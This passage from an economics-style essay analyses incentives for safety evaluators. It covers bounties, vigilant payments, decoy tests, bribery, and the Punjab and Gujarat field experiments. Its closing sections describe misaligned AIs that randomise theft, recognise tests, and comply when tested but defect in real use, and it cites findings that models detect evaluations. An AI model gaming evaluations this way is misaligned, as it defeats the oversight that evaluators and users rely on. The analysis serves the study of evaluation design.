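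Landes and Posner list four ways a bounty hunter might collect more bounties: inventing an offense, prosecuting an innocent person, encouraging someone to commit a crime, or waiting for a planned crime to happen instead of preventing it. They doubt that bounty hunters would commit these abuses more often than public police do, partly because convicting innocent people is usually expensive. They also note that private enforcers would pursue every profitable violation, including harmless acts that an overly broad law prohibits but the police sensibly overlook.

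Landes and Posner conclude that private enforcement works best where finding the offender takes little effort. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so society can leave the lawsuit to the victim. Burglars and tax evaders are harder to find. The American tax authority did pay informers, but at the time it gave them at most 10% of the extra tax it collected. Landes and Posner see this low limit as a way to avoid too much enforcement.

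Adamson and Rentschler add a reason to combine bounties with penalties for mistakes. In their model, a police officer divides a fixed budget between patrols and investigations. The officer earns a bonus whenever an interrupted theft ends in a punishment, and risks a reprimand if the person punished is innocent. Theft is lowest when the bonus and the reprimand are balanced. If the bonus is too large relative to the reprimand, the officer patrols more and investigates less. More innocent people are punished, and theft can rise because thieves have less reason to fear punishment, even as the share of cases that the police count as solved may improve.

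### Paying evaluators unless they miss something

A regulator can also pay the evaluator every time and take the money back if it misses a violation. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares this approach with a bounty in a model of "regulatory markets" for AI. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed these markets, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies have to hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them.

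In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in high-quality methods of detecting unsafe development. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their AI safely. High-quality methods cost the regulator 1 and detect each unsafe company 60% of the time, while low-quality methods cost nothing and detect nothing.

Bova and colleagues consider a government payment of 1.2 to a regulator. Under "bounty incentives" the regulator receives it for catching unsafe companies, while under "vigilant incentives" it receives the payment unless unsafe companies escape detection. The table gives the regulator's average profit, calculated with the paper's formulas.

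| Companies' behavior | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. If companies behave well whenever they see a good regulator, that regulator never catches anyone and never earns a bounty. A larger bounty doesn't help, and it makes matters worse if low-quality regulators sometimes catch unsafe companies too. Under vigilant incentives, the good regulator keeps its payment because there is nothing to miss. It does better than a poor regulator as long as the payment g satisfies

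g > 1/(1 − d²),

where d is the poor regulator's detection rate. When d is zero, any payment above 1 is enough, which is simply the extra cost of high quality.

#### Where better regulators are worth having

Deterring unsafe development isn't always desirable in this model. Skipping safety work lets a company finish sooner, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Companies choose safety on their own when that risk is high enough, and both they and society prefer speed when it is low enough. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where companies skip safety work although they would all be better off if nobody did. With their payoffs, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78% if skipping safety work makes development 1.5 times as fast, and from 75% to about 92% if it makes development four times as fast.

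In a simulation, 50 regulators and 50 companies copy whichever of their peers are doing better. With bounties, regulators stop investing, and companies behave as if there were no regulators. With vigilant payments, many regulators in the dilemma zone invest, and unsafe behavior becomes less common. Some persists because, once companies have become safe out of habit, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Regulators then lower their standards, and some companies become unsafe again.

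The payment can also be too large. Above about 2.8, a good regulator makes a profit even when it can't deter anyone, so it keeps punishing companies when society would prefer speed. Bova and colleagues worry less about this when a disaster would do great harm to outsiders. A government that inspected companies itself, with the same 60% detection rate, would end unsafe behavior throughout the dilemma zone but would slow far more development outside it. This comparison assumes the government never relaxes its inspections where they do no good.

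#### Why the order of moves matters

The advantage of vigilant payments depends on companies seeing the regulator's effort before they act. Suppose a testing service has no money of its own at stake and pays 7 for each test, and Bobble can't see whether the service will test its AI.

With a bounty of 100, the service is willing to test only if Bobble defects at least 7% of the time. The threshold is also 7% with a vigilant payment of 100, because skipping a test reduces the service's expected payment by 100 times the chance of theft. The bounty costs the regulator about 5.8 per encounter and the vigilant payment costs nearly 99, unless it can recover some of this by charging the service for its license.

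If the service can instead commit to a visible testing rate, the vigilant payment encourages it to deter theft, because it keeps the full 100 only if it misses no theft. The bounty discourages deterrence, because the service earns nothing when Bobble is honest. In the condition for deterrence, (1 − y)h > yr, a vigilant payment increases h, the harm the evaluator suffers from a missed violation, while a bounty increases r.

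#### What vigilant payments require

The government has to find out which violations the private regulators missed, so it needs its own means of monitoring AI companies. It also has to pay when nothing goes wrong. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that private regulators may not want a business that one missed violation could ruin. They also acknowledge that their model largely leaves out the problem of getting firms to take part.

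Nobody knows in advance how often good regulators would detect unsafe AI development. If the rate were very low, more money might not raise it, and the government might learn this too late to change course. The model also leaves out collusion and the possibility that companies come to control the regulators they hire. Bova and colleagues think that having many regulators would make this harder, but they don't test that.

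They warn that a government may create a bounty without meaning to. If private regulators win future business through a reputation for exposing violations, that reputation rewards them as a cash bounty would. A regulator whose clients have all become safe would then have no violations to build its reputation on.

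## Keeping a paid evaluator honest

A testing service, unlike Alice, has none of its own money at risk, whether it works for her, Bobble or the regulator. Suppose it receives a flat fee of 10 per test, a real test costs it 7, and Alice trusts any AI that passes.

| What the service does | What it earns |
|---|---|
| Tests the AI and reports the truth | 3 |
| Skips the test and reports a pass | 10 |
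| Passes a thieving AI so that Bobble will hire it for five more tests | 18 |
| Passes a thieving AI in return for a bribe of 100 | 103 |

Raising the fee by 1 adds 1 to the service's earnings whether it works honestly, skips the test or takes a bribe, and adds 6 if it wins repeat business. A higher fee therefore makes honest work more attractive only if the service can lose the fee by cheating. Skipped tests are especially hard to notice because, if Bobble is honest when it expects a test, a made-up pass is always correct.

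### Testing the tester

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check every night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but still gives him no reason to count. Earlier economists, including Strausz (1997) on delegated monitoring, generally avoided this problem by assuming that others could verify what the monitor saw.

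In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. In a second version, an owner sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk, and pays the monitor only if the monitor's report matches the instruction.

To apply this to the testing service, suppose the regulator secretly asks Bobble to submit a thieving AI as a decoy in one test in ten. The regulator stops any deal that would follow and pays Bobble 25 if the service fails the decoy. The service earns *a* for passing an AI that should be honest and *b* for failing a decoy. It earns nothing if its report doesn't match the regulator's instruction to Bobble.

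- Testing every AI earns the service 0.9a + 0.1b − 7 on average.
- Reporting a pass every time, without testing, earns 0.9a.
- Reporting a failure every time, without testing, earns 0.1b.

Testing is best when 0.1b and 0.9a are both above 7, so b must exceed 70 and a must exceed about 7.78.

| Share of decoys | Pay for a correct pass | Pay for catching a decoy | Average pay per test |
|---|---|---|---|
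| 50% | 14.00 | 14 | 14 |
| 10% | 7.78 | 70 | 14 |
| 1% | 7.07 | 700 | 14 |

The regulator can use very few decoys if it can afford to pay a very large amount for each one caught. The average pay is always twice the cost of a test, because the contract has to rule out two kinds of guessing. If a failing report had to include a recording of the AI stealing in the sandbox, the service couldn't report a failure it hadn't found. The regulator could then pay nothing for a pass and slightly more than 70 for each decoy caught, which averages just over 7.

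Unlike an ordinary bounty, this contract pays nothing for real violations, so the service doesn't profit when theft rises. It still reports any real thief it finds, because it can't tell thieves from decoys and would assume the thief was a decoy.

Decoys also waste deals, and with one test in ten, Alice and Bobble lose an average of 5 per encounter. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks. Similarly, Bobble could hide a harmless marker in the code of an honest AI, as long as only a real test would reveal it.

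Many organizations already use tests like these. The American agency that runs airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, sometimes includes images whose quality is already known.

In Rahman's model, it can also help to delegate monitoring to someone who doesn't pay the worker, because an owner who has to pay for every job he verifies would rather not verify any, unless he expects to need the worker again. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued instead that the monitor should own the firm.

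The contract fails if Bobble and the service share what they know. Bobble could submit a thieving AI on an ordinary day and tell the service that the AI isn't a decoy. The service would skip the test to save money, report a pass and collect its pay. Rahman notes that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but so much money is at stake that a regulator shouldn't count on it.

A second monitor hired to watch the first may need monitoring too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of monitors who care only about money, where any two neighbors can make a corrupt deal. It finds that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded.

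### Making bribes more expensive

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2016) study a monitor who sees an offense at no cost and can then take a bribe from the offender to report that none occurred. If the regulator discovers the lie, the monitor loses its wage. Without bribes, even a tiny wage would keep the monitor honest, because it would gain nothing by lying.

Suppose the regulator discovers one false pass in four. A testing service with a wage of w then loses an average of w/4 by lying, so it accepts any bribe above that. Bobble can afford a bribe of up to 125, the size of its temptation, so the regulator must pay a wage of 500 to prevent bribery. Future profits that the service would lose with its license can replace part of this wage.

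Ortner and Chassang show that the regulator can save money by paying different monitors different wages and keeping each wage secret from the offender. For example, it could pay nothing to one monitor in six and 500 to each of the others.

| Bribe Bobble offers | Chance that the service accepts | Bobble's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 1/6 | 25 |
| 60 | 1/6 | 15 |
| Just above 125 | Certain | 25 |

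Bobble can earn at most 25, which it could also earn honestly. The average wage is 417, a saving of one sixth. The best scheme spreads wages more evenly, so that a bribe of τ succeeds with probability 25/(150 − τ). Any bribe up to 125 then leaves Bobble with 25, and the average wage falls to about 321.

A fine on Bobble makes secrecy more valuable because a rejected bribe then costs Bobble more. If Bobble also owed 100 for failing the test, the fixed wage would still have to be 500, but the average wage under the best random scheme would be only about 153.

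These savings depend on Bobble knowing everything about the service except its wage. But some services are more reluctant to take bribes than others, and Bobble has to guess which kind it faces. Ortner and Chassang prove that random wages can then do worse than fixed wages on the same budget. Fixed wages are better if few monitors are only slightly reluctant and the number rises faster and faster as reluctance increases. Random wages are better if many monitors are only slightly reluctant and the number rises more slowly from there.

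A regulator probably can't measure monitors' scruples directly. The number of reported violations is a poor guide, because it may rise when monitors refuse more bribes or when more people offend. Ortner and Chassang suggest starting with a scheme that already pays a range of wages and comparing how often monitors at each wage report violations. Shifting the wage distribution slightly toward wages at which monitors report more often, at the same total cost, reduces crime. Offenders have already chosen their best bribe, so a small shift affects their profits almost entirely through how often monitors refuse that bribe.

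Using two monitors isn't a cheap way to prevent bribery. In one example, bribing both costs no more than bribing a single monitor who has twice as much to lose.

#### Whom to punish for a bribe

A regulator could also punish the company that pays a bribe or the evaluator that delivers the favor. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) compares these penalties in a three-player version of the inspection game. A briber decides whether to pay an official, who keeps the money whether or not they return the favor. An inspector, whom neither can bribe, decides whether to investigate.

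Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a bribe costs 25 and buys a favor worth 125. The official gains 10 from keeping a corrupt promise, perhaps because of social pressure. The inspector gains 20 from uncovering a completed deal and 5 from uncovering a bribe without a favor, and loses 5 if there is nothing to find. Penalties apply to offering the bribe and to doing the favor in return.

| Penalties | Inspector investigates | Briber pays | Official returns the favor | Completed deals |
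|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for each | 20% | 35% | 28% | 9.9% |
| 100 for the briber, 50 for the official | 20% | 32% | 36% | 11.7% |
| 50 for the briber, 100 for the official | 10% | 37% | 24% | 8.8% |

Doubling the briber's penalty reduces bribes but increases completed deals. The inspection rate doesn't change, because it depends only on the official's payoffs. The briber is then willing to pay only if the official returns the favor more often. This makes inspection more attractive, so bribes become rarer until the inspector is again indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

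Doubling the official's penalty halves the inspection rate but also reduces completed deals. By this argument, a regulator should punish the service that issues a false pass more heavily than the company that buys it. The result holds only when all three players randomise. If the official always returns the favor, Spengler's model reproduces Tsebelis's result that penalties don't affect the offense rate.

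### Performance pay and bribes

A regulator could try to outbid the offender's bribe by paying the evaluator for each violation it reports, but the offender can respond with a larger bribe. Spengler lists several models, including Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's from 1995, in which an official weighs a bribe against the reward for reporting the offender, and the two bargain over the size of the bribe.

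*Tax Farming Redux*, by Khan, Khwaja and Olken, uses a simple bargaining model to predict what happens when tax collectors earn a commission. Suppose a taxpayer owes 100 and the collector can reduce the bill to zero. Each would need 20 to make up for the risk or guilt of the deception. The taxpayer will then pay a bribe of up to 80, and the collector will accept no less than 20 plus any lost commission. With equal bargaining power, they settle halfway between the two amounts.

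| Commission | Least the collector accepts | Most the taxpayer pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 80 | Bribe of 50, no tax |
| 30% | 50 | 80 | Bribe of 65, no tax |
| 70% | 90 | 80 | No bribe, tax of 100 |

A moderate commission for tax collectors increases the bribe without raising any revenue, while a large one ends the corrupt deal. Taxpayers and collectors differ in how reluctant they are to deceive, so the same commission may increase the bribe in some cases and end the deal in others.

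Khan and colleagues tested this with the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. The province had 482 tax areas, each with a team of three officials. The researchers randomly assigned 218 areas to one of three forms of performance pay for two years. On average, teams on commission split 30% of their area's revenue above a benchmark. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

| Scheme | Effect on total revenue in the second year |
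|---|---|
| Commission on revenue | +14% |
| Commission, adjusted for accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction | +10% |
| Bonus based on a committee's assessment | +6% (not statistically significant) |

Most taxpayers in the areas with performance pay paid no more tax than before, but they reported that the going rate for a bribe was about a third higher than elsewhere and that people paid bribes more often. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors added to the tax rolls or revalued. Areas with performance pay had about 83 more of these properties than the other areas, which averaged 97. The owners of these properties reported much higher taxes but not the higher bribes.

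Collectors probably knew about many of these properties already, since more than half of the newly listed ones had been built before the experiment began. Commissions seem to have led collectors to use information they had previously withheld in exchange for bribes.

The simplest scheme succeeded for a government that mainly wanted revenue. Its estimated return on the money spent was 35–51%, and it didn't noticeably reduce taxpayers' satisfaction. It would be a riskier model for safety evaluations, because each dangerous product that an evaluator passes can do harm, while a tax department can benefit from a few large payments even if most people keep cheating.

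### Who should buy the evaluation

So far the regulator has been paying the service. Alice or Bobble could pay instead, and who pays matters even if the service is honest. Alice would be tempted to skip the test, but Bobble wouldn't be if Alice trusts only certified companies, because it gets no deal without a certificate.

| | Alice buys the test | Bobble buys a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| How often somebody pays for a test | 5/6 | Always |
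| Bobble defects | 7% | 0% |
| Alice's payoff | 16.25 | 25 |
| Bobble's payoff | 25 | 18 |
| Joint payoff | 41.25 | 43 |
| Highest price at which they trade | 20 | 25 |

The certificate also removes the equilibrium in which Alice walks out, since she can trust a certified Bobble whatever she believes about other companies. She never trusts an uncertified Bobble, because it would steal if she did.

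All of this depends on the certificate being true. If Bobble also chooses the service, an honest service may lose its business to a more lenient one. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

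### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a way to break this link between auditors and their clients. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit a pollution audit every year, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

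The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

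Toward the end of the second year, engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

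Here "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did.

Better auditors don't seem to explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution under the new one. Higher pay alone doesn't explain it either. The researchers estimate that the new fee was 21,000 rupees higher on average, but that taking and analyzing real samples added 26,000 to an auditor's costs. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

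About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers think those readings were genuine.

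The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. So honest evaluations changed behavior mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. But reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the new plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. With a higher fee but no checks, auditors could still take side payments, and with checks but no random assignment, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

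They describe the repeat visits as a good substitute for Rahman's planted violations. Repeat visits work because pollution varies, so an invented reading will often be wrong. They would work less well for Alice's test, because if nearly every AI is honest, a service that skips every test and reports a pass will nearly always agree with a second tester. A regulator that checks simple passes and failures therefore needs to use decoys or ask for details that only a real test could reveal.

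### Evaluators in the market for AI

Government regulators also need a reason to do their work. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model three populations whose members copy more successful peers. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The regulators receive funding when people use AI.

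Let x be the share of users who trust AI and y the share of developers who follow the rules. Enforcement costs a regulator k, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another v. In the basic model, a regulator that enforces the rules does better than one that doesn't by

−k − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing, however severe the punishment for developers would be. Alalawi and colleagues then add a government reward of b for catching an unsafe developer, which changes the difference to

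−k + x(1 − y)(b − v).

Like other bounties, the reward can support some safe development, but it disappears once everybody complies.

In a third version, users can see each regulator's record and refuse to use AI under a regulator that cuts corners. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding, f, and the difference becomes

−k + xf + x(1 − y)(b − v).

When all developers are safe and all users trust good regulators, this equals f − k. Enforcement now pays for itself as long as it costs less than the funding that depends on it. With funding of 4, a good regulator comes out 3.5 ahead if enforcement costs 0.5, but 1 behind if it costs 5. The mechanism also requires users to know which regulators do a good job, which may be hard to judge.

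In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three roles with these payoffs. Every player in a game used the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now several generations old. In single-round games, letting users see regulators' records led to more trust, enforcement and safe development with GPT-4o, but to little trust with Mistral Large. The payoffs were the same for both models, so the results are better evidence about these two models than about how regulators would behave.

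AI companies can also influence the organizations that test their models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate or sell them services. Their simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers, and language models can make the organizations' strategic decisions.

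The simulation's main experiment varied what the evaluator published. When the evaluator kept its test questions and scoring weights private, scores on most benchmarks came closer to user satisfaction, though on a few the gap widened. Secrecy can therefore make an evaluation more informative. But the experiment didn't vary who paid the evaluator, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator would stay honest if its income depended on a developer.

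deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a way to check AI evaluators against what happens after they approve a system. An auditor secretly selects a random sample of the system's real tasks in advance, and somebody later determines which of them failed. The same sample measures the system's failure rate and the evaluator's accuracy. If the true failure rate is p and the evaluator certified a rate of r, the evaluator's expected penalty is proportional to

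p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The evaluator's expected penalty is lowest when the reported rate r equals the true rate p, but the incentive to report truthfully is weak when failures are rare. If the true rate is 7% and the evaluator certifies 1%, misreporting adds only 0.0036 to the expected penalty. The evaluator saves 7 by skipping the test, so the regulator would have to multiply the score by more than 1,900 to outweigh that saving.

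The proposal has been tested only on synthetic data. It also requires someone independent to decide which tasks failed. deVadoss acknowledges that a company that controlled those decisions could corrupt the whole procedure.

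## Evaluations that err or can be gamed

An honest evaluator can still be wrong. In the example so far, the programmer's test has always shown what Bobble's AI would do, and the AI could neither beat the test nor notice it. Real tests miss problems, sometimes fail products that work as promised, and may look different from real use.

### How accurate the test has to be

Suppose the test catches a thieving AI with probability a and never fails an honest one. The regulator pays for a test in every deal, and Alice trusts any AI that passes. Theft then earns Bobble 150(1 − a) on average, so honesty is better only if

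150(1 − a) < 25, or a > 5/6.

This 5/6 is also how often Alice has to use a perfect test, because Bobble's decision depends on his chance of getting caught, which is the testing rate multiplied by the accuracy. If the test catches fewer than five thieves in six, testing everybody isn't enough.

A test that catches 70% of thieving AIs doesn't induce cooperation here on its own, even if it's free. Theft earns Bobble 45 on average, so Bobble always steals if Alice trusts the AIs that pass. Alice knows this, so she turns away even the AIs that pass, and there is no trade.

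A fine of f for failing the test can make up the difference. Honesty is better when

150(1 − a) − af < 25, or f > 125/a − 150.

| Accuracy | Average return on theft, without a fine | Fine needed for failing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | None |
| 70% | 45 | 29 |
| 50% | 75 | 100 |
| 30% | 105 | 267 |

At 70% accuracy, a fine of 29 for failing the test is enough, compared with 125 if there were no test. If the regulator also detects every theft afterwards and charges the same fine for it, 20 is enough. Neither the test nor the fine would work alone, since a fine of 29 for theft would still leave Bobble with 121. Combining them is most valuable when Bobble has few assets for the regulator to seize. Below about 45% accuracy, the fine for failing has to be larger than 125. A fine for theft would then work just as well without any tests, if the regulator could detect the theft and collect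 the money.

Repeating a weak test helps if its mistakes are independent. Running a test with 70% accuracy twice then catches 91% of thieving AIs, for a total fee of 14. But if the test has a blind spot, the second run misses what the first one missed. In the earlier example, Bobble could skim a smaller sum, for a total of 60. If the test couldn't detect skimming, Bobble would still do better by skimming than by being honest, however often Alice ran it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an evaluation can only limit harm that the evaluator can recognise.

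### False alarms

Now let the test also fail an honest AI with probability e. Without a fine, honesty is better when 25(1 − e) > 150(1 − a), which means that an honest AI must be more than six times as likely to pass as a thieving one. With a fine for failing, the condition becomes

f > (125 − 150a + 25e)/(a − e).

The table keeps the accuracy at 70%.

| Honest AIs that fail | Fine needed | What an honest Bobble keeps on average |
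|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 25.0 |
| 5% | 33 | 22.1 |
| 10% | 38 | 18.8 |
| 20% | 50 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 69 | −3.1 |

If the false alarm rate is above about 28%, the fine drives honest companies out of the market, as wrongful fines for theft can. Below that rate, false alarms do less damage than one might expect, because the fine needed alongside the test is small.

Test errors also create a credibility problem. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would know that any failed test was a mistake and would want to go ahead with the deal. But if she ignored failures, Bobble could steal. With no fine and a free test that catches 90% of thieves and fails 5% of honest AIs, Alice is willing to act on a failure only if Bobble defects at least 1.4% of the time, so in equilibrium it does. To eliminate the remaining theft, a mandate would have to require Alice both to run the test and to turn away every AI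 that fails it.

### An AI that leaves its choice to chance

Even a test without errors may not reveal what an AI will do. Bobble could instruct its AI to draw a random number at the last moment and steal only if the number falls in a certain range. The programmer could then learn from the code how likely the AI is to steal, but not whether it will.

Suppose Alice always evaluates and finds that the AI steals with probability d. She has already paid the fee, so she trusts the AI if

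25(1 − d) − 100d ≥ 0, or d ≤ 20%.

Bobble's average payoff, 25 + 125d, rises with d. It therefore submits an AI that steals 20% of the time, the highest rate at which Alice will still trust it, and earns 50 on average. Alice's gains and losses from the deal cancel out, so she ends up 7 worse off after the evaluation fee. She would rather not pay for the evaluation, but without one Bobble would steal every time. So she walks out, just as she did before evaluation was possible.

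Kovařík and colleagues (2024) find the same collapse in their own trust game. With payoffs of 20 for honest dealing and 100 for betrayal, the evaluated party can betray one time in six (20/120) before the evaluator refuses to deal.

The regulator's instruments also work differently in this case:

- A subsidy slightly above 7 restores trade, but the AI steals in one deal out of five and Bobble keeps the whole gain of 50.
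- A mandate to evaluate makes Alice walk out, because she expects to lose the fee.
- A fine for theft has no effect on the 20% until it exceeds 125, since up to that point Bobble still gains from every increase in d.
- A mandate with a pass mark works. If Alice has to refuse any AI that steals more than 1% of the time, Bobble submits one that steals 1% of the time, and Alice earns 16.75 after the fee.

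The pass mark works because it stops Alice from being as lenient as she would like once she has paid for the test. Here she lacks a commitment to a standard as well as the commitment to evaluate.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the evaluated party sees the other player's move before acting, this kind of evaluation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The evaluated party can threaten to respond harshly to every move except one, and offer just enough after that one to make it acceptable. The evaluator then gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she has no reason to pay for an evaluation. Alice's game belongs to this class because Bobble's AI acts after she has handed over her savings.

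#### Where evaluation still helps

In some games, learning the probabilities is enough. In one, Alice can choose a safer arrangement, such as registering her business where taxes are higher but the banks are more secure. Honest dealing then earns each side 10 instead of 20, and a betrayal transfers 25 instead of 100. Her partner, Bob, uses a robot that can't tell which arrangement she has chosen.

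Bob can no longer raise the betrayal rate to one in six, because above about 12% Alice switches to the safer arrangement, which is worse for him. If an evaluation costs 2, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which Bob usually submits a robot that betrays 12% of the time, but in 8% of encounters submits one that always betrays. Alice evaluates in 31% of encounters and otherwise chooses the safer arrangement without evaluating. She averages 3.4 and he averages 17.2, while both would get 0 without evaluation.

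The safer option has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Alice couldn't solve her problem with Bobble by handing over only a quarter of her savings, because that would reduce her possible gain and loss by the same proportion.

Evaluation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose there are two projects and each player prefers a different one. Bob usually chooses Alice's preferred project but occasionally switches to his own, which gives her a reason to check.

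In other cases, the randomness itself makes evaluation safe. In the earlier example of the two founders, a randomly generated password would protect the profits even if one founder examined the other's plans. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining which games benefit is NP-hard, so a regulator again has no quick general test.

### Tests that the AI can recognise

An AI might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. If Bobble's AI recognised 30% of tests, behaved honestly in those and stole everywhere else, an otherwise perfect test would catch it only 70% of the time. Given the accuracy threshold, testing every AI stops working once the AI recognises more than one test in six.

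*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* studies this problem with a simple evaluation game. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI, sees whether it complies or defects, then decides whether to deploy a second copy. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with the evaluator's, gets nothing if the evaluator doesn't deploy it and gains by defecting if she does.

In the main example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, provided that it never writes insecure code in testing. The result depends on what the AI knows:

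- If a misaligned AI defected in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail a test. Starting from even odds, a clean record would leave less than 1 chance in 20,000 that the AI was misaligned.
- If it always knows when it is being tested, it complies in every test and defects in every real task, so a clean record reveals nothing about its intentions.
- If it can never tell and gains nothing from honest work, its best strategy is to defect about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it defects about 10 times instead of 10,000.

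In the last case, the tests catch most misaligned AIs and also restrain the ones they miss. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls these two effects screening and disciplining. Screening keeps a misaligned AI out of use, while disciplining makes one that is in use behave better, because it has to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

#### How many tests Bobble needs

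In this model, the AI faces N tests that look exactly like the real task. It doesn't remember earlier tests, so it has to cooperate with the same probability p each time. This assumption is more plausible for a computer program than for a person, because the evaluator can restore a program to the same state before every run.

Suppose Alice trusts the AI only if it cooperates in all N tests. Bobble then chooses p to maximise

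p^N × (25p + 150(1 − p)).

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is what Bobble earns after passing. The best choice is p = 1.2N/(N + 1), or 1 if that value exceeds 1.

| Tests | AI cooperates | AI passes every test | AI steals if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 10% |
| 4 | 96% | 85% | 4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

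With one test, Alice would have to be bound to her promise, because a 40% risk of theft is too high for her to trust even an AI that has passed. With five, Bobble is fully honest. Five trial runs therefore achieve what exact knowledge of the AI's probabilities could not. Alice forgives a known 20% risk, but the rule of accepting only a perfect record does not. At 7 each, the five tests would cost 35, more than Alice earns from the deal but less than the 50 it creates. (Chen and colleagues treat tests as free.)

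Disciplining works so well here because Bobble would rather be honest than lose the deal. Chen and colleagues mainly study a worse case, in which a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than behave well. No number of tests can make that AI fully honest, but screening still works. For example, if it gains 1 from bad behavior and loses 1 from good behavior, its chance of passing falls from 25% with one test to about 5% with three and 0.04% with ten.

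If the AI instead remembers its earlier tests, the evaluator can keep it unsure whether it is being tested by randomising the number of tests. She must commit to deploying the AI at whatever point the random draw selects. Chen and colleagues prove that without this commitment, a plan with a fixed maximum number of tests is no better than deciding without testing, because the AI knows that whatever follows the last possible test is real.

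#### Hints and certainties

Tests can still be useful when an AI has some information about its situation. Chen and colleagues show that, even in the worse case, an evaluator with enough tests can screen out nearly every misaligned AI, as long as everything the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The AI may then strongly suspect that a task is real, but it can't be certain.

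The result can fail if some signs appear only in real use. A misaligned AI may then do best by complying until it sees one of these signs. It would pass every test, however many the evaluator runs, so the evaluator gains more from making the tests resemble real use than from running more of them.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct internally represents the difference between tests and real use. By this measure, existing deception tests looked like tests rather than real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, reports that frontier models sometimes detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. Repeating a test doesn't fix this error, because an AI that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

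### Paying for accuracy or for frequency

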